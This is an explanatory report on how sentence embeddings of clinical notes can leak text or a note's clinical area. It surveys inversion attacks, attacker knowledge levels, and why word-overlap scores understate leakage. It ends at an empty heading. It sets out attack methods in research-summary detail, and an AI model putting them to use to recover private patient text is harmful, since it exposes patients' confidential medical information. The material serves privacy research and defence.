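# What Sentence Embeddings Reveal When the Text Cannot Be Recovered: Clinical Area and Other Coarse Attributes

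## What a sentence embedding is and who might read one

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search tools, chat assistants and hospital record systems use embeddings to find passages by meaning, even when the words differ. Organisations usually store them in a vector database, which software searches by similarity, and some of these databases hold embeddings of medical notes or private correspondence.

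To a person, an embedding is an unreadable row of decimals, so an organisation may be inclined to treat it as a safe substitute for the text. Researchers test that assumption mainly through embedding inversion, in which they produce a text from the embedding and compare it with the original. Some attempts recover the text word for word. Others fail, but that is weaker evidence of privacy than readers tend to assume, because a person who cannot recover the wording of a medical note may still be able to tell which branch of medicine it belongs to.

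### From a text to a vector

An encoder is a model that turns a text into its embedding. Given an invented cardiology note, "Patient admitted with crushing chest pain and raised troponin" (troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood), the encoder splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a single list of numbers, or vector, from the whole sequence. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, write the encoder as a function $\phi$ that maps a sequence of $n$ tokens to a vector of $d$ numbers, where $n$ varies with the text and $d$ is fixed. A nine-word note and a full-page discharge summary therefore give vectors of equal length, provided the summary fits within the encoder's input limit.

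The value of $d$ depends on the encoder. *Points, Vectors and Payloads*, a lesson from the vector database company Qdrant, lists four common encoders, whose vectors have 384, 768, 1,536 and 3,072 numbers. A vector of 1,536 numbers takes up 6 KB at ordinary precision. The chest-pain note has 61 characters, so a vector of that size needs about a hundred times as much storage as the note. Size alone therefore gives no reason to think that the wording of a short note is gone.

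A single number in the list usually has no meaning that a person could name. The useful information lies in how one vector stands to others, and the usual measure of that is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{A\cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The result ranges from −1 to 1, with 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

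Here is an example with two-dimensional vectors. Suppose an encoder gave the chest-pain note the vector (4, 3), a note about "tight chest, cardiac enzymes high" the vector (12, 5), and a note about a child's itchy rash the vector (−5, 12). The top of the fraction for the two heart notes is 4×12 + 3×5 = 63 and the bottom is 5×13 = 65, so their similarity is 0.97. For the chest pain and the rash, the top is 4×(−5) + 3×12 = 16 and the bottom is again 65, so the similarity is 0.25. Only the direction of a vector matters, so (8, 6) would have a similarity of exactly 1 with (4, 3). *Unlocking electronic health records*, which describes a system for answering questions about patients, applies the same calculation to 1,536-number embeddings of discharge summaries and radiology reports.

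Encoders commonly learn this geometry through contrastive training. Developers supply pairs of similar and dissimilar texts, then adjust the model to place similar texts closer together and dissimilar texts farther apart. According to *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy* (2025), the pairs may come from curated sources, such as questions and answers on a web forum, or software may generate them from unpaired texts. Developers trained the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 on more than a billion curated pairs.

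*Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) gives the quantity that training lowers, known as the loss. For a text $s$, a similar text $s^+$ and a dissimilar text $s^-$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(s,\,s^+)}}{e^{\cos(s,\,s^+)}+e^{\cos(s,\,s^-)}}$$

where each cosine compares the embeddings of the two texts. With the invented numbers above, the chest-pain note as $s$, the other heart note as $s^+$ and the rash as $s^-$, the loss is 0.40. Had the encoder put the chest-pain note as close to the rash as it now is to the other heart note, and the other way round, the loss would be 1.12. Training consists of many small adjustments that bring the figure down across millions of such examples.

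Training with this formula favours whatever separates similar texts from dissimilar ones, and among clinical notes the branch of medicine is an obvious candidate. The formula has no term for exact wording, so it doesn't directly reward either preserving or removing the words.

Encoders differ in how well the distances between their vectors reflect clinical meaning. *Clinical Note Comparison and Data Retrieval Via Embedding Vectors*, a 2026 preprint, tested this by deleting, altering or paraphrasing parts of clinical texts and measuring how far each vector moved. Deleting or altering content moved the vector further than paraphrasing did. On average the encoders got the direction of change right, but some made errors in individual cases. Qwen3-Embedding-8B made no errors of direction, while multilingual-E5-large made them in 13.8% of cases. Distances between vectors are therefore better evidence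 about a collection of notes than about any one note in it.

### What a vector database stores, and why

A vector database usually stores more than vectors. *Towards Reliable Vector Database Management Systems* (2025) describes a storage layer that also holds metadata and references to the raw data. Pinecone is a commercial vector database, and its *Data modeling* guide describes a record as an identifier, a vector and optional metadata. Qdrant's records are similar, but it calls the record a "point" and the metadata a "payload". Pinecone's sample record includes the text itself in the metadata, and the guide recommends readable identifiers, such as a user's ID followed by the type of data and an item number. A hospital that followed this pattern might store the chest-pain note under a patient number, with the date, the ward and the full sentence beside the vector.

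One reason to keep such a database is search. A similarity search for "heart attack" has a good chance of finding the chest-pain note, which a keyword search would miss because the note contains neither word. Papavassiliou, Ferretti and colleagues (2026), in *Building Semantic Search for 9 Billion Notes*, describe a change from keyword search to similarity search at Evernote, a note-taking service, where the vectors occupy 1.8 TB.

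The other common reason is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question with the help of passages from a document store. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Software cuts the documents into chunks, and an encoder embeds each chunk. When a user asks a question, the system embeds it too, finds the chunks with the most similar vectors, often reorders them with a second model, and puts their text into the language model's prompt. The language model needs the text itself, and the system uses the vectors only to find it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* that the search returns the identifiers of the closest vectors, which the system then uses to fetch the matching records from storage. The system must therefore keep a way to get from each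 vector to its text, whether in the same database or elsewhere.

Hospitals have begun to use these systems in daily work. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant with retrieval-augmented generation inside the record system of a European university hospital, where 1,028 people used it over five months. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Heidelberg University Hospital that drafts treatment recommendations for blood cancers. It searches more than 2,000 earlier cases from tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Each case has separate vectors for parts such as the clinical history and the diagnosis, and by default the search discards matches with a cosine similarity below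 0.7. The database stores each vector with a document identifier, the section name, the disease category, the source file path and an anonymous case number.

These links have a clinical purpose. *Medi-Gemma* (2026), a decision support system, attaches a patient identifier to every chunk so that a search about one patient cannot return another patient's notes. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) also keeps the mapping from chunk to patient, because its task is to decide whether a particular person qualifies for a trial. The links would also be useful to anyone who copied the database.

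Keeping the original text beside its embedding is harmless in some settings. The cancer-care agent in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* does this with medical guidelines, which contain no patient's history. If patient notes were stored this way, a thief who obtained the records could read the text, so what the embeddings reveal would hardly matter. It matters most in the arrangement that Morris and colleagues examine, where the data owner keeps the text and sends only embeddings to an outside hosting service. The service returns the position of the best match, and the owner looks up the document. Any claim that the hosting company cannot learn what the notes contain then depends on what the embeddings reveal.

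### Two questions about a stored vector

Suppose an employee of such a hosting company has the vector of the chest-pain note and nothing else about that patient. Can the employee recover the wording? Can they infer a property of the text or of the patient it describes?

Embedding inversion tries to recover a text's wording from its embedding. Attribute inference predicts a property of the text from the embedding, with or without rebuilding the text. The main example below is clinical area, the branch of medicine a note belongs to.

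An embedding can reveal a note's clinical area even when the note's wording cannot be recovered. The chest-pain note contains neither "cardiology" nor "heart", but any doctor would immediately recognize its clinical area. An inversion attempt that produced "Man seen for tightness in chest, cardiac enzymes high" would get nearly every word wrong and still reveal that area. A classifier might reveal it without producing a sentence, since it only has to choose one label from a short list. A person who recovers the full wording can usually work out the clinical area by reading it, but failing to recover the wording does not show whether the area can be recovered.

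### Levels of attacker knowledge

In this report, an attacker is anyone who holds the vectors and tries to learn something about texts they have no right to read. This could be someone who stole the vectors or a curious system administrator. What they can learn depends on what else they have.

Li and colleagues rank attackers by how much access they have. The first has a full export of the database, the second has a partial export, and the third has no export but can use the same encoder. The last has access to neither the database nor the encoder, and can only tamper with public datasets of ready-made embeddings that others may download. Their attack plants harmful vectors in a database rather than reading the ones already there, so the ranking only partly applies to attackers who want to read embeddings. Most published tests of that kind of attacker cover four situations.

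| Attacker knowledge | How someone might come by it | What it allows with the chest-pain note |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors alone | A copied file of vectors, without identifiers or any mention of the encoder | Finding which other notes resemble it |
| Vectors and a known encoder | Work at a hosting service whose customer uses a public encoder | Embedding a guessed text and comparing the result with the stored vector |
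| Vectors and labelled examples | A leaked part of the database in which the clinical area of each note is known | Training a classifier on the known notes and applying it to this one |
| Vectors and metadata | A copy of the whole database | Reading the date, the patient number or the diagnosis beside the vector |

An outsider who has only the vectors is in the weakest position but can still see how the notes group together. When Zoller and colleagues plotted the embeddings of their case collection, the cases clustered by major diagnostic group. The outsider could find clusters like these but would need other knowledge to name them. The Heidelberg collection has 1,120 cases of plasma cell disorders, 666 of lymphoma and 197 of leukaemia, so a person who knew roughly what the department treats could make a fair guess from the cluster sizes.

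An attacker who knows the encoder is in a much stronger position. Morris and colleagues assume an attacker who can run the encoder on any text, and so can embed a guess and compute its cosine similarity with the stored vector. If the similarity is exactly 1, the guess is almost certainly the original, because two different texts rarely share an embedding. For short, formulaic notes, checking guesses this way could recover the text without an elaborate inversion method.

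An attacker who knows the encoder can also easily obtain labelled examples by embedding public medical notes whose clinical area is known. Even if an organisation keeps its encoder secret, the length of the vectors narrows the candidates. The four encoders on Qdrant's list, for example, each produce vectors of a different length. An attacker without the encoder may instead hold original texts together with their embeddings, perhaps from an earlier leak. These pairs are more useful than labels alone because the attacker can train an inversion model on them and also read the clinical area from each text.

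Metadata can make inference unnecessary. In the Heidelberg database, for example, the same record holds the vector and the disease category. Even without a diagnosis, metadata that includes a patient identifier can turn a guess about an anonymous note into a guess about a person. The situations in the table can also occur together, and it is ordinary for an attacker to have both a copy of a whole database and a public encoder. A test that gives the attacker only vectors will understate what such a copy exposes.

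### The clinical text collections

Real patient notes are confidential, so published experiments often reuse the same few collections. One is MIMIC-III, which contains de-identified records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, including staff's free-text notes. Because the real names had been removed, Morris and colleagues used a version with fake names added, and their results on names apply to those fake names.

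MIMIC-IV is its successor, and the free-text notes are in a separate de-identified collection, MIMIC-IV-Note, on PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data. Access requires credentials, a training course and a signed data use agreement. The developers of the robotic ultrasound system in *SAMe* (2026) met these conditions before they built a searchable index from the notes.

MTSamples is a public website of sample medical transcription reports sorted by specialty, so each report is already labeled with its clinical area.

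## Recovering the exact text from an embedding

Published attempts to recover text from sentence embeddings go back to about 2020. Early methods recovered individual words, later ones produced whole sentences, and in 2023 a method called Vec2Text recovered most of its short test passages word for word. Other researchers have since confirmed that result under the original conditions, but they have also found many conditions under which recovery is partial or fails.

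### From loose words to sentences

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, tried to recover the words of a sentence without their order. They used four encoders to embed 100,000 sentences from books, and trained attack models on other sentences for which they had both the text and the vector. One model predicted separately whether each word in its vocabulary was in the sentence. Most of the words it predicted were correct, but it missed more than half of the words in the original sentences. Another predicted words one at a time, with each prediction depending on the earlier ones. Its F1 score, which balances the share of predicted words that are correct against the share of original words found, ranged from 55% to 74%. Training on Wikipedia instead of books lowered the score by less than five points, although the Wikipedia training set was four times as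 large.

Song and Raghunathan summarized their results as recovering 50% to 70% of the input words. How much that discloses depends on which words are recovered. In the nine-word chest-pain note, "troponin" alone would let an attacker name the clinical area, whereas "patient", "with" and "and" would reveal almost nothing, even though they make up a third of the note.

Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, reran both kinds of model on five newer encoders and checked which words the models found. Most were stop words such as "to" and "the". Neither model found even 3% of the named entities, such as people, places and organisations. This shows that a respectable F1 score can come mostly from words that reveal nothing, but it doesn't overturn the 2020 scores, because the encoders and texts were different.

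Their own method, the Generative Embedding Inversion Attack (GEIA), writes a sentence instead of listing words. It gives a language model the stored vector in place of the first word and trains the model to continue with the original text. Each new word depends on the vector and the words already written. GEIA recovered around 40% of named entities in casual chat and around 15% in text drawn from Wikipedia. To check how much a language model could produce without the vector, the researchers gave another model only the first word of each chat sentence. That model scored 13 on ROUGE-L, a 0–100 measure of words shared in the same order, while GEIA scored between 56 and 65, so most of the overlap came from the vector.

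GEIA's main weakness was specialised vocabulary. One test question was about the population of Fresno, and seven of ten attempts failed to recover the city's name. Most of them still produced something close to "What was the population of the city in 2010?" An attacker reading that output would know the subject of the question but not the place.

### Vec2Text

Morris and colleagues aimed for the exact wording. They treated inversion as a search for the text whose embedding lies closest in direction to the stored vector $e$:

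$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x}\cos(\phi(x),e)$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder and $\hat{x}$ is the text that gives the highest similarity. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{144}$ sequences of 32 tokens, which is too many to try, so the search needs a good starting point and a way to improve on it.

Vec2Text uses two trained models, an inverter and a corrector. The inverter generates an initial guess at the text from the stored vector. The software then embeds that guess with the same encoder that produced the stored vector. The corrector takes as input the stored vector, the guess, the guess's vector and the difference between the two vectors, and generates a revised guess. The software embeds the revised guess and repeats the correction step.

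Morris and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The initial guess had the right name, country and profession but gave his birth as Erlangen, 1974, and its similarity to the stored vector was 0.85. The next version had the right year and mentioned glass, with a similarity of 0.99. The fourth version matched the original exactly. In this example the method recovered the broad facts before the details, so an attacker who stopped at the initial guess would still have learned that the text was about a German artist.

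For the main test, the researchers trained Vec2Text on five million Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens and embedded with GTR-base, an openly available encoder. The initial guess never matched the original exactly, but 40.6% of the outputs did after 50 rounds of correction. Keeping several candidate texts from round to round, a technique called beam search, raised the figure to 92.0%.

Two further experiments show that the method's accuracy depended heavily on comparing the embedding of each guess with the target embedding, and hardly at all on the initial guess. A corrector that never saw the embedding of its own guess recovered 4.2% of the texts exactly after 50 rounds without beam search, against 52.0% for the corrector that did. When the researchers replaced the initial guess with random tokens, the method still recovered half of the texts exactly after 20 rounds.

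Vec2Text did less well on text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial encoder from OpenAI. It recovered the exact text of 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens, but only 8.0% of passages that averaged 81 tokens.

The researchers also tried the method on 32-token extracts from MIMIC-III notes with fake names. It recovered 26% of the extracts exactly and 89% of the full names. One extract that it didn't recover exactly came from a note about an infant who "remains orally intubated". The output had "remains intubated orally", misspelled the surname and garbled some abbreviations, but a reader would still learn that the patient was an infant with a breathing tube.

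### What later tests confirmed

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) at the University of Amsterdam checked these results using the original code and trained models. Their exact-match rate was 94.0% on the 32-token Wikipedia test, compared with 92.0% originally, and 8.1% for the OpenAI encoder at 81 tokens, compared with 8.0%. They therefore reproduced both the success on short passages and the steep fall on longer ones.

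On unfamiliar kinds of text, Seputis and colleagues' results matched the original ones less closely. These results are measured in BLEU, a 0–100 score for shared word sequences. On short questions from the website Quora, the new score of 95.1 was nearly the same as the one Morris and colleagues had reported. The new score was much lower on BioASQ, a collection of biomedical texts (8.6 versus 22.8), and on a set of short news items (57.7 versus 80.7), but higher on Climate-Fever (54.8 versus 44.9). Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original team used several versions of the inversion model, and they found that some of the original samples contained as few as 90 texts. The original scores for unfamiliar text are therefore less certain than the main result, and those for biomedical text may be too high.

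Both studies used encoders that are several years old. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, extended the test to two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained new Vec2Text models on web passages and tested them on five kinds of text, with 800 samples of each. Every sample was 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of the chest-pain note. The table shows the share of exact matches, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

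| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

Elaasar and Lopes warn against concluding from the health-related figure that medical records are especially easy to recover. Their samples are chatbot prompts selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "hospital", and many may follow stock patterns like "What are the symptoms of...". Clinical notes, by contrast, contain abbreviations, measurements and broken grammar. Elaasar and Lopes also did not measure whether the outputs preserved sensitive attributes, so their results do not show how often such attributes can be recovered.

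These figures may underestimate what an attacker could do. The attack made at most five corrections and did not use beam search, which had more than doubled exact matches in 2023. In the Amsterdam tests, more rounds and more candidates both improved recovery. Elaasar and Lopes state that their study does not establish an upper bound on attack performance. They also trained each model only once, so small differences between encoders may be due to chance.

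### Attacks that need less access

Vec2Text needs many texts paired with their vectors, and it must be able to embed new guesses during the attack. If the encoder is public, an attacker can make the pairs. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each would have cost $35 at 2023 prices. These requirements, which critics often call unrealistic, are a serious obstacle mainly when the attacker cannot use the encoder or does not know which one it is.

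Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, studied an attacker who has 8,000 leaked text-embedding pairs but no access to the encoder. The attacker trains a substitute, made of a public encoder and a small adapter, until its vectors and the similarities between them resemble the leaked ones. The attacker then trains a text generator to invert the substitute's vectors, so that it might also invert the real ones. ROUGE-L scores ranged from 10 to 22, compared with 5 to 15 for a generator trained only on the leaked pairs.

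This attack did not recover the exact wording. In the same study, however, Huang and colleagues report 80% to 99% accuracy in identifying attributes such as age, sex and disease from embedded MIMIC-III notes. How much of that accuracy came from the embeddings depends on each attribute's base rate, because always guessing the most common value can also score well. Even so, the difference between the two results is a good reason to test for attributes separately from text recovery.

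An attacker with fewer pairs can use ALGEN, which Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, built around a simple conversion between encoders. The attacker first trains a text generator on vectors from an encoder of their own, using public text. The leaked pairs serve only to find a matrix $W$ that converts the stored vectors into the attacker's format:

$$\min_{W}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\left\|e_A^{\,i}-e_V^{\,i}W\right\|^2$$

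There are $b$ leaked texts. For text $i$, $e_V^{\,i}$ is the vector from the organisation's encoder and $e_A^{\,i}$ is the vector from the attacker's. The formula defines the matrix that converts the organisation's vectors so that they are as close as possible to the attacker's. A standard calculation finds this matrix in one step.

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 on ROUGE-L across six encoders, while random vectors scored 7. Chen and colleagues call an attack with a single leaked pair partly successful, but it scored about 10, barely above random vectors. Scores fell to between 15 and 22 when the generator was trained on a different kind of text. Even on vectors from the attacker's own encoder, which need no conversion, the generator scored only 54. The generator's limits therefore explain much of the lost wording, and a better generator might recover more from the same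 vectors.

In one case, ALGEN also recovered the meaning of a text without its wording. Given the vector of a French phrase about an organic compound containing only carbon, a version trained on English produced "a chemical compound composed of carbon". The two phrases share almost no words, so a score based on matching words would be close to zero.

Other methods need no leaked pairs but do need to query the encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes one of these, ZSInvert, in a comparison of inversion methods. A general-purpose language model drafts a text, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it, while a search keeps the versions whose embeddings are closest to the stored vector. ZSInvert does not require training a model for the particular encoder. It recovers key information about a text's meaning, but not necessarily the exact wording.

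*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar principle but builds its text token by token. A language model generates possible continuations, and a local encoder embeds them. The software also sends some of them to the organisation's encoder and uses the vectors it returns to improve a conversion between the two encoders' vectors. It then ranks the continuations by how natural they sound and how well they fit the stored vector. Because this conversion is made afresh for each stored vector, the attacker doesn't need to know what kind of text to expect.

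On the two OpenAI encoders tested, Zero2Text scored about 25 on ROUGE-L for both general web text and biomedical text from PubMed. Unlike the trained methods above, it was almost unaffected by the switch to medical language. Kim and colleagues present this as a large improvement on Vec2Text, which scored about 8 or 9. But they trained Vec2Text on only 1,000 pairs from another kind of text, whereas the original used five million, so the comparison is weak evidence about an attacker who can easily produce more pairs.

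*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a method that does not need to embed each new guess. It starts with every word hidden and uses the stored vector to guide how it fills them in, rather than writing from left to right. Detecting or limiting queries to the encoder would therefore give an organisation little protection against such an attack.

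All the methods that Raelijohn and colleagues compare require either access to the encoder or leaked pairs. Keeping the encoder's identity secret may not prevent that access, because their experiments show how to narrow down which encoder a search system uses. They sent queries to the system and compared the documents it returned with those that each of several known encoders would have returned. They could rule out any encoder that gave a different set of documents, and well-chosen queries, including strings of random letters, ruled out many at once. The technique assumes that the document collection is public and that the encoder is on the list of candidates. A private archive of patient notes would not meet the first condition, though a hospital might use the same encoder for a public collection.

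### Why recovery fails

Length has the clearest effect on exact recovery, which requires every token to be right. A method that got each token right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would recover 72% of 32-token texts exactly but only 28% of 128-token texts. The Vec2Text results for OpenAI's older encoder follow this pattern. As length increased from 32 to 81 tokens, exact matches fell from 60.9% to 8.0%. The F1 score for individual tokens fell only from 96 to 84, so most of the words in the longer passages were still recovered.

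When exact recovery fails, a lack of room in the vector is unlikely to be the reason. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 128-token text takes up at most about 1,900 bits, while the 768 numbers of a GTR-base vector hold about 24,600 bits at 32-bit precision. But the encoder is not directly trained to keep the exact wording. Two long texts that differ in one word can have nearly identical vectors, which leaves an attack little to guide it towards the right version. Morris and colleagues did not test texts longer than 128 tokens, although many encoders accept thousands, so their results provide little evidence about whether a full discharge summary can be recovered from its vector.

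Unfamiliar vocabulary also makes recovery harder. An inversion model combines evidence from the vector with what it has learned about likely text. When the vector leaves two words equally plausible, the model tends to choose the one that was more common in training. Vec2Text was generally more accurate on words that were frequent in its training data, although it could assemble some unseen words from familiar pieces.

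The MIMIC-III test gives an idea of the size of this effect. Exact recovery was 26%, compared with 92% in the Wikipedia test, which used the same encoder and 32-token limit. Among the clinical terms, the method did best on general words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst on detailed descriptions with terms such as "posterior" and "hypoxic". Some of the most specific terms are also the most informative about clinical area, but a note usually contains several clues to its area, and an attacker may need only one.

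A third cause is the inversion model, which may be unsuited to the task whatever the text. Morris and colleagues had trained separate models for passages of up to 32 and up to 128 tokens, and only the second was available to the Amsterdam group. It recovered 4.8% of 32-token passages exactly, compared with 60.9% for the model trained for that length. The passages came from the same collection and the encoder was the same, so anyone who saw only the lower figure would badly underestimate how much of the text could be recovered.

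The same group tried to recover passwords, which have little meaning for an encoder to capture. The Vec2Text model for GTR-base recovered none. The one for OpenAI's encoder recovered 36% of the easy passwords and 4% of the hard ones, without any training on passwords. Both the encoders and the inversion models differed, so the test cannot show which caused the difference in recovery. Testing only the GTR-base combination could have led to the false conclusion that passwords are safe in embedded form.

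### What a failed attempt measures

A successful inversion proves that the vector contained enough information to recover the text, at least when combined with the attacker's knowledge of language. If an inversion fails, the score alone does not show whether the wording is missing from the vector or present in a form that the attack could not use.

Morris and colleagues compared several inversion methods on the same test of 32-token Wikipedia texts embedded with GTR-base. The 2020 word-set method and the 2023 GEIA method both recovered 0% of the texts exactly, while Vec2Text recovered 92%. Anyone who had tested those vectors with only the older methods could have reported that inversion failed completely, even though the vectors were just as vulnerable to Vec2Text.

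Organisations have to defend against real attackers, who may have limited skill and computing power, so a failed test with a strong, well-matched attack is useful evidence of how hard it currently is to recover the wording. But the result applies only to that attack, on that kind of text, with that encoder. It may also become outdated, because a thief can keep a copy of the vectors and try again when better methods appear.

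Even if the wording could never be recovered, the embedding would still contain other information. Morris and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to GTR-base vectors, which cut the BLEU score to 13% of its original value but reduced the quality of search results by only about 2%. Seputis and colleagues found the same overall pattern on five collections. The search results show that the noisy vectors still grouped texts by meaning. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that an attack trained on noisy vectors might recover more of the wording, and they caution that a low BLEU score does not rule out coarser inferences, such as clinical area and treatment regimen.

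## What reconstruction scores measure and what they miss

Researchers usually judge an inversion attack by a reconstruction score, which compares the attack's output with the original text. Several of these scores come from machine translation and summarisation, where the aim is to match a reference text. An output can reveal a patient's condition despite scoring low, or score high and name the wrong condition.

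Two invented reconstructions of the chest-pain note show both problems. The original, "Patient admitted with crushing chest pain and raised troponin", is a cardiology note. One attack might produce "Myocardial infarction treated in the coronary unit". This shares no word with the original, but a myocardial infarction is a heart attack, so the clinical area is right. Another attack might produce "Patient admitted with crushing abdominal pain and raised lipase". Seven of its nine words are correct and in the right order, but lipase is an enzyme that rises when the pancreas is inflamed, so a reader would place the note in gastroenterology.

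### Scores that count matching words

Exact match is the share of outputs identical to the original, usually ignoring capitalization and spacing. Both reconstructions fail, and so would an output that changed only "troponin" to "troponins", even though it would disclose everything in the note.

BLEU gives partial credit for shared sequences of one to four words. In the abdominal-pain version, 7 of the 9 single words also occur in the original, as do 5 of the 8 pairs, 3 of the 7 triples and 1 of the 6 four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root:

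$$\left(\frac{7}{9}\cdot\frac{5}{8}\cdot\frac{3}{7}\cdot\frac{1}{6}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.43$$

On the 0–100 scale that many papers use, this is 43. BLEU's penalty for outputs shorter than the original doesn't apply here. The heart-attack version scores 0.

Token F1 ignores word order. It combines precision, the share of output words that occur in the original, with recall, the share of original words that occur in the output. Both are 7/9 for the abdominal-pain version, so its F1 is 0.78. The formula treats keywords and stop words alike, although *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes token F1 as a measure of keyword recovery.

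ROUGE-L depends on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words, the output has $c$ words and the original has $r$, then

$$P=\frac{L}{c},\qquad R=\frac{L}{r},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the abdominal-pain version, $L$ is 7 and both texts have nine words, so ROUGE-L is 0.78. For the heart-attack version, $L$ and ROUGE-L are both 0. Word order can greatly affect ROUGE-L. An output with all nine original words in reverse would have a token F1 of 1 but a ROUGE-L of only 0.11, even though a reader could easily put the words back in order.

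Because these scores treat all words alike, they can rank a less revealing attack above a more revealing one. In *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) reran GEIA, the 2023 method that writes whole sentences, and the 2020 method that predicts a set of words. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the word-set method had a higher token F1 than GEIA for all five encoders (35 to 39, compared with 32 to 36). But it recovered only 2% to 3% of the named entities, while GEIA recovered 12% to 17%.

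### Scores that look for meaning or particular facts

BERTScore compares words by meaning. A language model gives every word in both texts a vector that depends on its context. For each word of the original, the software finds the most similar word in the output, then averages the similarities:

$$R=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\max_{j}\cos(x_i,y_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th word in the original and $y_j$ that of the $j$-th word in the output. The same calculation in the other direction gives precision, and the usual F1 formula combines the two. "Infarction" can therefore receive some credit for its closeness to "chest pain", but so can "abdominal" for its closeness to "chest", because both words describe where a pain is. Elaasar and Lopes therefore warn that BERTScore does not measure the recovery of sensitive attributes.

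Researchers disagree about whether a privacy test should count paraphrases as leakage. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026) rebuilt medical text from the updates that hospitals exchange when they train a model together. They left BERTScore out of their main results because it can give a high score to a paraphrase, which they do not regard as literal leakage. That choice suits a study of wording, but it would be a mistake in a study of clinical area, because a paraphrase such as "myocardial infarction" reveals the area as surely as the original words do.

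Named-entity recovery counts how many particular facts, such as people, places or diagnoses, appear in the output, but the rules differ between studies. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) checks whether any of a sentence's sensitive words appears in its reconstruction. Parampottupadam and colleagues compiled 1,440 clinical terms from 100 discharge summaries and counted how many appeared anywhere in the reconstructed summaries. The most successful of their three attacks recovered 260, or 18%. This shows that some clinical vocabulary survived, but a term could be counted even if it appeared in the wrong patient's summary.

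Most entity counts also require an exact string match. If the entities in the chest-pain note are "chest pain" and "troponin", both reconstructions score zero, even though one correctly reports a heart attack.

A language model can also judge reconstructions. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) introduced ZSInvert in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* and tested it on emails from the energy company Enron. They showed GPT-4 each original email with its reconstruction and asked whether the reconstruction leaked any information about the original. One reconstruction was ungrammatical but still showed that someone was being congratulated on a promotion to MD.

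| Encoder | Token F1 (0–100) | Judged to leak information |
|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen | 21.6 | 92% |
| gtr | 30.0 | 88% |
| gte | 34.8 | 82% |
| contriever | 63.9 | 86% |

The encoder with the lowest F1 had the highest leakage rate, so an organisation that chose an encoder for its low F1 would have picked the one the judge rated worst.

The judge's question is lenient, though, because an output that revealed only that an email concerned work could count as a leak. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often GPT-4's answer was yes when the reconstruction came from a different email, which would have shown how much of the 92% is due to the leniency of the question. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a similar test on 50 emails, in which the attack first translated vectors from an unknown encoder into the format of a known one. For some pairs of encoders, the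 judge found leaked information in as many as 80% of the emails. With so few emails, the margin of error is more than ten percentage points either way.

None of these scores ranks the two reconstructions of the chest-pain note correctly by clinical area. The BERTScore and judge entries are estimates.

| Score | What counts as success | Heart-attack version | Abdominal-pain version |
|---|---|---|---|
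| Exact match | Identical text | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU | Shared sequences of one to four words | 0 | 0.43 |
| Token F1 | Shared words in any order | 0 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-L | Shared words in the same order | 0 | 0.78 |
| BERTScore | Words with similar meanings in context | Some credit | Probably more credit |
| Named-entity recovery | "Chest pain" or "troponin" in the output | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Language-model judge | Any information about the original | Probably yes | Probably yes |
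| Clinical area | Cardiology | Right | Wrong |

A judge could tell them apart if the question were narrower, for example whether the output identifies the branch of medicine.

### Names recovered at a low score

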